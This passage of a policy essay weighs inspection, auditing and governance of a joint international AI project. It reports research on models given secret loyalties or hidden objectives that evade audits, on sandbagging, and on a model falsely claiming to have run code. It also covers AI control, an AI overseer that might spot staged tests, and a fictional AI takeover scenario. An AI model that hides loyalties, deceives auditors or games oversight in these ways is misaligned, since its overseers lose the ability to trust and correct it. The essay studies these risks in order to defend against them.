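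Britain had little basis for objecting because the institute tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The White House only had to ask two companies, without breaking a treaty or expelling anyone, and Anthropic appears to have agreed. Both cases show that even a close ally's access can depend on what the host government currently wants, and that a company with business to protect may not resist on the overseers' behalf.

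They do not show how the United States would treat an international body with a legal right to inspect. A treaty could specify which sites and models inspectors may see, exempt them from export controls, and treat a late or refused visit as a breach. The host would also need to change its laws, or an official could still apply the old rules to a visiting inspector. In response to the June order, the University of Surrey recommended that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would have given Britain grounds for a formal complaint in September, though not necessarily a faster answer.

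Legal rights of access make refusal more serious, but states can still refuse, as Iran's treatment of international nuclear inspectors shows. A treaty body might also worry Washington more than the British institute did, because its staff could include citizens of hostile states. In principle, a third party that reported only whether a country was complying would let that country prove it without revealing its secrets to rivals. Coe and Vaynman caution that both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that neither could infiltrate it. That was hard to believe of UNSCOM after American technicians used its cameras to spy.

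Two decisions by one administration within four months are too few to predict what later governments will do. Neither involved a leader trying to hide misuse. Both restrictions ended within weeks, which suggests that excluding foreigners harms the host too. In June the affected company was losing business, and some news outlets thought the government feared foreign competitors would catch up while an American model went unused. A secret government project would have no paying customers to complain. It might also have nobody to publish the government's orders, as Anthropic did with the terms of the June order on the day it arrived.

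### A leak from a shared project

Governments that fear sharing sensitive technology can point to Urenco, a uranium enrichment project that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up by treaty in 1970. The three countries pooled their work on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for power stations or, with further processing, for bombs. In 1972 a Dutch subcontractor hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Two years later he helped translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, and later led the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

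Khan reached the documents through a subcontractor, on a job that existed because Urenco's partners worked in different languages. He was not an inspector, and none of the three governments had sent him. A joint AI project would also need contractors, interpreters and technicians, and strict vetting of the official delegations would not screen them. A national project can also lose secrets through its suppliers, but each additional country brings more firms and people to check.

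An AI leak could do damage faster than a leak of centrifuge designs. Pakistan had stolen designs, but it still had to buy specialised parts abroad and spend years making the centrifuges work. A thief with enough chips could start using stolen model weights within hours. Stolen training methods would take longer to exploit because the thief would still have to train a model.

Even after the Khan affair, the countries that owned centrifuge technology agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1983 to allow short-notice visits to the halls where the machines ran. The centrifuges' casings hid the most valuable parts of the design, but inspectors could check the surrounding pipes for changes that might allow the plant to make bomb-grade uranium. AI has no equally convenient physical cover, so negotiators would have to protect its secrets through rules about where inspectors work and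 what they take away.

### Ways to show less

The simplest rule is to keep the inspection on the host's premises. An inspector would enter a guarded room, test the model on the host's machines and leave with notes that the host had checked for secrets. This would protect the model's weights better than it would protect the training methods.

A foreign inspector would see only the model that the host had loaded for her. A fingerprint of its weights could show whether the president's office used the same version, but only if someone also took one at that office. The host's engineers could also record her questions, work out what she suspected and train the next version to give harmless answers. Secret tests would be harder to prepare for, but the host would have to run software it had not examined on the same machines as the model's weights, its most valuable file.

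The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host facing a surprise inspection protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. Chemical inspectors can still take samples, but AI inspectors under the same rules would have little to examine if the computers were logged off.

Staged access would begin with a less revealing step, such as questioning the model, and allow inspectors to see logs, code or weights only if they found a reason to continue. They might never find one if a model's secret loyalty were well hidden. Suppose that questioning raises suspicion about such a model in one case out of five, and that a full inspection finds the loyalty in four cases out of five. If inspectors fully inspect only the models that raise suspicion, they find 16% of planted loyalties. If they also fully inspect a randomly chosen quarter of the other models, they find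 32%, but hosts with nothing to hide would have to reveal their code in about a quarter of cases.

A third method is to use a test that reveals only what both sides have agreed to in advance. For the missile treaty of 1987, American negotiators devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the result good enough. An AI test could run inside the host's building and report only "pass" or "fail" on, say, whether a model could help design a pathogen. Recomputing part of a training run in a sealed room applies the same idea to training records.

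Short answers can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. Ten honest yes-or-no answers can identify one training method among 1,024. A careful host would therefore want to approve each question, but this would also let it reject questions for reasons other than protecting secrets. The members could agree on a fixed list of questions before anyone was under suspicion, but developers would then know exactly which tests their models had to pass.

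Inspectors also can't learn from a pass or fail result why the model passed or failed. If a model failed a test for secret loyalties, they would need the training data to find out who had caused the problem, and that data is among the host's most valuable secrets. If it passed, they would know only that this test had not detected a secret loyalty.

Answers to agreed questions could reveal something about how a leader uses a model. An automated check of the logs might report each month how many requests came from the president's office and whether any used a version without the usual restrictions. If the number jumped before an election, the other governments could ask for an explanation. The president could say the requests concerned a military emergency, and the other governments would need his permission to read them and check.

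## Whether an insider could make the model favour one country

An American inspector at the Votkinsk missile plant could have lied about what she saw or stolen a design, but she could not have changed which side controlled the missiles. Someone who helps to build an AI model might be able to make it secretly serve only one of the governments that own it, even if they all hold equal shares.

Suppose five governments use a jointly built model to prepare for trade talks. It gives all of them sound advice on most subjects, but when a question affects one of the five, it recommends slightly worse terms to the other four and gives plausible reasons. If anyone asks whether it favours a country, it answers no. Any single answer would look normal. Comparing all the answers might reveal the pattern, but the governments would rarely want to show one another their negotiating advice.

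The loyalty could also spread to later models, as it does in the longest scenario in the Forethought coup report. *AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that this could happen when developers train new models on material generated by existing ones. Dismissing a dishonest inspector ends her influence, but if an engineer had tampered with a model, the project would also have to examine every later model that the tampered one had helped to make.

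### Bias, backdoors and loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne describe three ways in which a model could serve an attacker. A biased model favours one side on political subjects. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a specific trigger sets off the harmful behaviour. A model with what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty would work out how to help its beneficiary in each new situation. They thought that existing models could not do this, but that models might be able to in the near future.

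A general bias is the easiest to find because it shows up in many answers. Auditors could describe a border dispute to the model twice, swapping the countries' names the second time, and compare the replies. They would then have to decide whether any difference came from tampering. A model that learned mostly from English text might favour American views even if nobody had tampered with it, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A joint project might never agree on a neutral answer about Taiwan.

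They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. Among insiders, they single out company executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A joint project would make it harder to distinguish foreign states from insiders, because an engineer from a national delegation would be an insider backed by a foreign state.

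### What auditors have found so far

In the best-known attempt to find a hidden objective, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model in 2025 to seek high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, even where those scores didn't match what users wanted. Four teams then searched for the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. One exercise with four teams is too small to give a success rate, and the objective had nothing to do with countries.

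Human teams cannot repeat a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, with up to ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58%. Both figures are averages over all 14 behaviours, some as obvious as constant flattery, so they do not measure how often an auditor would notice loyalty to a state.

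Tools that examined the models' internal workings did worse overall than the best questioning tools. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained a model. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest. It sometimes had good evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues think real hidden behaviours could be harder to find than the ones they planted.

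*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied something closer to the president's case. The researchers gave models of three sizes a loyalty to one politician. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action that would benefit him. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations where those circumstances arose, and otherwise the models behaved as ordinary assistants.

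Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models from outside in five standard ways, varying how much they knew beforehand. When they didn't know whom a model favoured, they got no revealing answers, even if they knew which circumstances to ask about. When they knew the politician's name, asking the model directly worked best, getting a revealing answer 10% to 17% of the time, depending on the model's size.

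Those rates are more useful than they look because an auditor can ask many questions. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being revealing, 30 questions would have a 96% chance of producing at least one revealing answer. But when one question fails, similar questions tend to fail too. Lamerton and Roger also gave three more models the same loyalty using a smaller share of harmful training data. No method got a revealing answer from those models more than about 3% of the time.

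Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random samples from each dataset and rated how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven top-rated samples came from the harmful part. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three top-rated samples did. One bad sample could be enough to start an investigation, but random checks tend to miss rare items in training data, as they do in training logs, so the monitor might have to read nearly everything. The harmful conversations in this test were also openly extreme. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which tampered data got past a monitor that had been told exactly what to look for.

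Auditors can also wrongly flag harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities, rather than their loyalties. The auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, then got two right once they could retrain the models. Lamerton and Roger also found false positives. Even when the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, their smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before they had given it any loyalty, compared with 40% afterwards. In a joint project, a false positive could lead one government to accuse another of sabotage.

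*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that may help to identify models with hidden behaviours. It retrains a small part of a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the hidden behaviour tends to learn it faster than one that doesn't. The method distinguished between the models in five pairs that ordinary questioning could not tell apart. It also worked on seven of the AuditBench models, though the one that favours Russia was not among them.

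Kane and colleagues also tried their method on an openly available model known to claim it had run computer code when it had not. Partial retraining brought out this behaviour at 64% of the strength that full retraining produced. Two other behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in this model stayed at zero. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so nobody yet knows how much it would add.

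Partial retraining could save a lot of work in a search for loyalties, because auditors would need to guess the beneficiary but not the circumstances in which the loyalty appears. Suppose there are 50 possible beneficiaries and 200 possible sets of circumstances. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits for each combination they tested, and at that rate testing all 10,000 combinations would take 200,000 audits. With partial retraining, auditors could instead compare how readily the model learned to favour each of the 50 beneficiaries. They would have to allow for innocent differences, since a model may learn to favour a country more easily if that country appears often in its training data.

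### More suspects and more auditors

Each nationality in a joint project adds people who might tamper with the model, but also people who would suspect it of favouring a particular country or leader. The politician experiment suggests that having such a specific suspicion is valuable. A Japanese team would test for loyalty to China, and a Chinese team for loyalty to the United States. Both might also test for loyalty to the American president personally, which his own officials would be slow to propose.

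To compare the two effects, suppose each country's staff have a 2% chance of planting a loyalty in a given model. A national project with no outside auditors then has a 2% chance of producing a disloyal model. With five countries, the chance that at least one plants a loyalty is almost 10%, but the other four can look for it. The table shows the chance that a loyalty remains undiscovered.

| Chance that one team finds a planted loyalty | Five countries, each team working from separate evidence | Five countries, all teams working from the same evidence |
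|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| 33% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

If the teams work separately, the joint project is safer than the national one as long as each team finds a planted loyalty at least a third of the time. If all four rely on the same tests, and so succeed or fail together, they need to find it 80% of the time. The 2% is invented, but any other small number would give almost the same thresholds.

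The AI auditor in AuditBench succeeded more than one time in three on average but less often than that on the hardest models, and outside questioning succeeded far less often than that in the politician experiment. On present evidence, adding nationalities could easily make a secret loyalty more likely if their auditors can only question the model. However, this comparison understates the risk from a national project, because a leader who knows that nobody outside will look may be more willing to try to create a secret loyalty.

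### Conditions that favour the auditors

Access to the training data and weights would help auditors most. The teams that succeeded in the exercise by Marks and colleagues had both. Auditors need the data to screen it, and they need a copy of the model that they can alter to partially retrain it. Internal access alone may not help much. AuditBench found that tools for looking inside a model often added little, but it did not test what an auditor could learn from the training data. The drawback, as with any close inspection, is that each delegation would learn the project's methods.

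Auditors also need a record of every change. Banerjee and Aarne propose logging each change to the training data, where the data came from, who approved a model for use and what tests it had passed. They concede that a complete record of every training step would probably need too much storage. But even a partial log would help show who was responsible. A hidden preference for China would not prove that China had planted it, because another member might have done so to get the Chinese delegation expelled. Investigators would need to know whose account made the change and who approved it.

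Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve the most sensitive changes. A joint project could require these approvers to come from at least two states, so that an insider would need either a foreign accomplice or a change that looked harmless to a foreign reviewer. This would do little if the second state depended on the first for its defence. A frontier project may also make many changes a day, so the rule would slow the work, and tired reviewers approve things they have not read. The members might therefore apply the rule only to changes to the training data and the model's goals.

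Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that a government could buy AI from several developers and have the systems check one another's work. A joint project with a monopoly could do this only if separate groups of its engineers built their models independently.

Even a project that did all this could miss a loyalty in the model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend AI control, which means using a model on the assumption that it may be compromised. The members would confine it to narrow tasks, monitor what it did and keep it away from systems where it could do serious harm. These limits would protect them best in routine work and would be hard to maintain in a crisis, when governments would most want the model's advice on strategy and have the least time to check it.

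### AI systems as neutral overseers

If national loyalty makes people unreliable inspectors, an AI system might seem a better choice. It has no pension or family for a government to threaten. It could also ease the conflict between proof and secrecy. Working in a sealed room, it could read every request from the president's office, report only whether any had broken the rules, and then have its memory erased. A president who would never let a foreign official read his military plans might accept this arrangement.

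But someone has to build the overseer, and each side would distrust a system built by the other, just as it would distrust the other's warhead detector. This distrust is harder to resolve for AI than for a detector, because examining a model's internals does not yet reliably show what it will do.

Each government could instead bring its own system and run it on the same logs. If both systems found compliance, everyone would have reason to believe the result. If they disagreed, people would have to look at the evidence the host wanted to keep private. Disagreements would be common even if neither system had been rigged. If each were wrong about one month in 20, independently, they would disagree in almost one month in ten, or about once a year. A host with something to hide could cause more disagreements by setting its system to reject every accusation, as the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates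 did in Korea.

A jointly built overseer would give a single answer, but it would need the same protection against insiders as any other joint model. It would be an even more attractive target, because whoever made it favour them could break the rules undetected. The members might use a third system to audit it, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the people who built that system.

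A model could also serve its own goals instead of any country's. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes American and Chinese AI systems that help their governments negotiate a treaty. In the darker of its two endings, the two systems design a successor to enforce the treaty. Each government believes that its own AI has protected its interests, but the successor serves the two systems' own goals and eventually wipes out humanity.

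The story is not evidence that this would happen, and its plot depends on systems far more capable than their human supervisors. But the worry also appears outside fiction. Banerjee and Aarne list AI systems with their own goals among the possible attackers, and think such a system might tamper with its successor's training. Rivalry between governments would offer little protection, because American and Chinese auditors would each check whether the overseer favoured the other country, and an overseer with its own goals might pass both checks.

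Governments could reduce the risk by giving an AI overseer a narrow task and letting people decide how to respond to its reports. They could also test it with staged breaches that only a few officials on each side knew about. An overseer that missed 20% of breaches at random would have a 99% chance of missing at least one of 20 staged breaches. But an overseer that could distinguish staged breaches from real ones might report all 20 and still fail to report a real breach involving the president.

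## Who would hold power inside a joint project

An overseer, whether a person or an AI system, can report a breach but usually cannot punish it. In a joint project, a governing board would decide on punishment, and the member with the most votes might be the one that broke the rules. The most detailed plan for such a board is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which borrows from the satellite consortium of the 1960s. Its core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries a real say over relatively few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Washington would find this easier to accept than equal votes, but it would also give an American president most of the powers needed to capture the project.

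### Counting the votes

In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not tried to train a frontier model without permission or attacked a member. The project would sell the last 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only governments could vote.

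Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone, but a major one would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. How much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on which shares vote:

| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
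| 77 (companies have bought the 23 for sale) | 67.5% | None |
| 67 (only the founders vote) | 77.6% | None |

If all 100 shares are voted, the nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds threshold. If one founder of average size refused, the others would have 65% and would need support from outside the group.

If companies buy everything that is for sale, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77 votes, enough to reach two-thirds alone. This assumes the rule counts only voting shares. If it means two-thirds of all equity, the United States would still need 14.7 percentage points from the 25 that other governments hold. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two-thirds of "vote share", which suggests that only voting shares count, but MacAskill does not work through this case. Countries in good standing that are not members might also have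 no votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

The American margin would be thin, because the United States would fall below two-thirds of the votes if other governments bought just over one of the 23 points. But until the first such sale it could have 67.5%, and it could probably control the timing of sales too, because that is not listed among the major decisions.

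The only check would then be that six founders must agree, so the president would have to win over five of his eight allies. However, this check appears only in MacAskill's summary of the plan. His draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and does not mention the founders' separate consent. The omission is probably a slip, since he warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. It would be a serious one in a real treaty, because amendments are also major decisions, and a country with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the rules by itself.

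### Decisions that escape the stricter rule

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes which company builds the AI and what limits apply to its goals. Those limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person. But the list does not include choosing the project's head of security or the auditors who would check for such loyalty. The United States could presumably make both choices alone.

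Members would also agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval. Granting that approval is not on the list either, so the United States might license an American company's training run and refuse a Japanese company's.

Enforcement is a major decision that requires a two-thirds vote, but this rule would protect the United States more than it restrained it. Even if every share voted, the other countries would have only 48% of the vote, so they could not pass a penalty against the United States without American votes.

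MacAskill's plan also has no rule for deciding whether a disputed matter is major. If a simple majority of weighted votes settled it, the United States could declare a decision ordinary and then take it alone. Intelsat avoided this problem in its assembly of member governments, where each country had one vote. Under its 1971 agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, matters of substance needed two-thirds of the countries voting, and a simple majority decided whether something was a matter of substance, so the United States could not settle that question alone. An AI project could keep weighted votes for its budget and give each country one vote in disputes about which decisions are major.

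Smaller members would also need representation on the board. MacAskill would give a board seat to each country with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and no seat. The Netherlands, despite its importance to chip-making, would be near that threshold. Intelsat let groups of five or more small investors from the same region share a governor, however little they had invested.

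### How the American share of Intelsat fell

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its own power. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite network alone but wanted partners because a shared system would win it friends in the Cold War. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough.

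The interim agreement of 1964 based votes on expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, including those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which helped bring the American share to 60.1%. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%. COMSAT managed the system. It was a private company that Congress had created, and its board included three presidential appointees.

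Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 points on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

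If all shares vote, MacAskill's plan is very close to the 1964 arrangement. The United States would need about 31% of the other members' votes for an important decision, as it did then. If companies bought the shares for sale, the United States might not need any of the other members' votes.

The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% regardless of use. COMSAT lost its role as manager of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. American negotiators had expected something like this and accepted it in return for a quick deal and control over the first important choices, such as what type of satellite to use. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969 and remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001.

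MacAskill's draft treaty also promises permanent rules later, but the United States would have less reason to give up influence than it had with Intelsat. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A lead in AI might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that this would make the United States less willing to trade away later influence. Intelsat also needed its partners, because a satellite is little use for calling Brazil without a ground station there. An AI model would run just as well after the other owners had left. Armed forces had their own satellites, so Intelsat would have been of little use to a president who wanted to stay in office by force.

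Even while Intelsat was working well, American arms export rules made it hard for the consortium to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes. The order that shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that such rules could restrict an AI project much more, particularly if an American company developed the AI under contract, as MacAskill envisages.

Under his plan, the allies would have more leverage than Europe had in 1964, because they control parts of the chip supply. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. MacAskill suggests that the other countries form a coalition before they approach Washington. The coalition could threaten to withhold chips or machinery, close its markets to American AI, or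 start a rival project modelled on Airbus, which European countries set up to compete with Boeing. This leverage would shrink once the United States had enough chips, so the allies would do better to insist on firm rules at the start than to rely on a promise to renegotiate.

### The Baruch Plan and the fear of being outvoted

Allies may join a project in which they can be outvoted, but rivals are much less likely to, as the United States found when it proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan, asked the new UN Atomic Energy Commission to support an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and inspect the rest. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs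 only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. Its UN representative, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council in March 1947 that the majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on that majority's goodwill. He had grounds for concern, because at the end of 1946 the commission had approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. An authority with a similar balance could have decided where Soviet power stations were built and who ran them.

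Stalin might have refused even with a veto. He had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. But fear of a hostile majority was a reasonable objection whatever his motives, and China could raise the same objection to MacAskill's plan. China could join only as a non-founding member. If it bought all 23 points on offer and received its portion of the shares for countries in good standing, it would have about 24% of the votes, less than the third it would need to block a major decision. The nine founders, with 67%, could outvote it on everything, including changes to the treaty.

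Negotiators therefore face a choice between two arrangements that have already failed. The Korean armistice commission gave each side a veto and could not reach findings. Baruch's plan offered no veto, and the country it most needed stayed out. MacAskill's plan would in effect give a veto to the United States alone, which might get the project started but would free its strongest member from the constraints on the others.

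The American officials and scientists whose work Baruch's plan drew on also considered what would happen if a country seized the international plants on its own soil. They did not expect to make this impossible, but they proposed spreading the plants among many countries, so that others would have similar facilities, and treated a seizure as an unmistakable warning. A government that seized a uranium plant would still have had to make bombs, which would have given the others time to respond, whereas one that seized a working AI model could start using it the same day.

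### If the host takes the site

MacAskill would also put half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could seize the equipment on their territory if the United States broke its promises. But one government would control the American half, while the other half might be divided among eight. Kill switches and split weights are meant to offset this imbalance.

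A kill switch works better if it stops the machines unless permission keeps arriving. If it instead waits for an order to stop, the host can easily defeat it by cutting the cable that would carry the order. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. The required number of messages can be set so that no single country can stop the project but any two-thirds of them can. If the eight smaller founders held the keys, six would have to stop sending messages to shut the machines down, so a president could keep them running with the help of three.

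The weights need a different safeguard, and the project could encrypt the file and divide the key using a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three people knows one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six of nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes at least six points to determine.

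The table compares what a president would need from his allies, assuming that each ally has a 30% chance of going along with him and that he already has enough votes to pass the two-thirds test. The last column counts Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a bloc.

| What the president wants to do | Allies he needs | Chance if all eight decide separately | Chance if the four act as a bloc |
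|---|---|---|---|
| Take an ordinary decision | None | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the data centres running, if six refusals stop them | 3 | 45% | 36% |
| Win a major vote or unlock the stored weights | 5 | 6% | 23% |
| Keep the data centres running, if one refusal stops them | 8 | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The 30% is invented, but the order of the rows does not depend on it. MacAskill's version, in which every founder's leader has access to the switch, is far stronger than a two-thirds rule if it lets one leader act alone. It also allows one leader to obstruct the project. Winning a major vote is hard, but it becomes almost four times as likely when four close allies decide together.

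All these chances assume that the locks work. A host with soldiers in the building and its own engineers would have time to look for a way round them. The engineers could try to replace the parts that check for messages, or move the chips to machines without those parts. If the messages were due once a week, they would have up to a week before anything stopped. A shorter interval would leave them less time but make it more likely that a network fault would shut the project down by accident.

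The split key protects the weights only while they are in storage. To use a model, the data centre has to unlock it and load it into the chips, and it would probably be there on the day of a seizure. Engineers could then try to copy it from memory. Chips can keep data encrypted until the moment of use, but this relies on the kind of hardware security that researchers have repeatedly broken. An insider at the American contractor might also have made a copy months earlier.

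If one copy of the model got out, the kill switches would be much less useful. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and American cloud companies have plenty that no foreign leader can switch off. The allies should therefore care more about protecting the weights than about being able to shut down the data centres. If they had to choose, it would make sense to keep the working model outside the United States and let American users send it questions, though the United States would be unlikely to agree.

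Even if both locks held, the United States would keep the engineers and what they had learned. If it took over 300,000 H100 chips from private companies and ran them at half their rated speed, it could train a new model at the plan's limit of 10²⁷ operations in about eleven weeks. The project's own models might be much larger, so the new one could be weaker. The locks would have given the other governments some months, which would help if they used the time to cut off chip supplies or strengthen their defences.

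The split key might also deter a seizure, because six of the eight smaller founders could unlock the weights without the United States. If they kept an encrypted copy and their half of the data centres, they could run the same model and help one another resist. A president would then gain no monopoly by seizing the American site. American negotiators would probably notice this and insist that nobody could unlock the file without the American part of the key, which would remove the deterrent.

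MacAskill mentions a milder alternative to the kill switches, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the chips were divided in proportion to equity, the eight founders other than the United States could destroy 22% of them, leaving the United States with the rest. Destroying them would be expensive and would barely slow a president who had already taken the model.

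None of these devices would respond to a takeover that stayed within the rules. The president could use his ordinary votes to appoint loyal auditors, favour a friendly contractor in smaller matters, and give his own office more access to the model. No single step would clearly justify turning off machines that allied hospitals, banks and armies might by then depend on. The eight governments could agree in advance on a few events that would trigger a shutdown, such as the expulsion of foreign staff or a refusal to let them take a fingerprint of the weights. A leader who had promised to act would find it harder to wait for someone else to go first.

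### A company open to the world's investors

Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that a new treaty organisation is the best way to restrain a host. In his open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. Rivals such as China could take part, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country. He argues that this is fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. It is also close to how the industry already works, so it could begin without years of negotiation.

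The protection against seizure would come partly from law. In the revised version of his paper, Bostrom argues that American courts protect property better than they protect treaties. Congress can pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it. The rest of the protection would come from self-interest. If senators, business leaders and pension funds had money in the company, they would have a reason to oppose a president who tried to take it. Mining companies in unstable countries bring in powerful local families as partners for the same reason.

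These protections would protect investors' money better than they would stop a president from taking control of a model. Courts award compensation after the government has taken the property, and even a trillion-dollar award would not return control of the AI to shareholders. Bostrom concedes that the United States has frozen or seized foreign owners' assets during national security crises. Wealthy Americans might not object to a takeover if the president let them keep their profits or offered them more.

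A president may not need to take ownership of an AI company. Bostrom lists many of the powers the American government already has over defence contractors. It can place officials in their factories, make them put government orders first, decide which employees may see secret work, and limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. A president could use the same powers over an AI company to get the newest model before anyone else and keep foreign shareholders from learning what he did with it. The government cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 without taking any shares.

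Shareholders might also have less control than their numbers suggest. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares with equal rights to profit but one, ten or 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third, holders of the third class would own 1% of the company but have 85% of the votes. He would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but suggests that the most powerful shares could go to "key parties", so those are the people a president would have to win over.

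Bostrom would add some of the same physical safeguards as MacAskill, including foreign data centres and shared kill switches, and these safeguards would have the same weaknesses. Competing companies could still check one another, but Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or many. If there were only one, the government might help it buy its competitors.

A listed company would also have to tell the public more than a secret government project would. Bostrom says AI companies have preferred to stay private partly because listing brings disclosure rules, closer scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. These requirements give people worried about capture a reason to favour a listing, because an engineer who noticed unusual requests from the president's office would have a legal way to report them. Bostrom mentions that a company could minimise regulation and disclosure by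 listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, but this would remove much of that protection.
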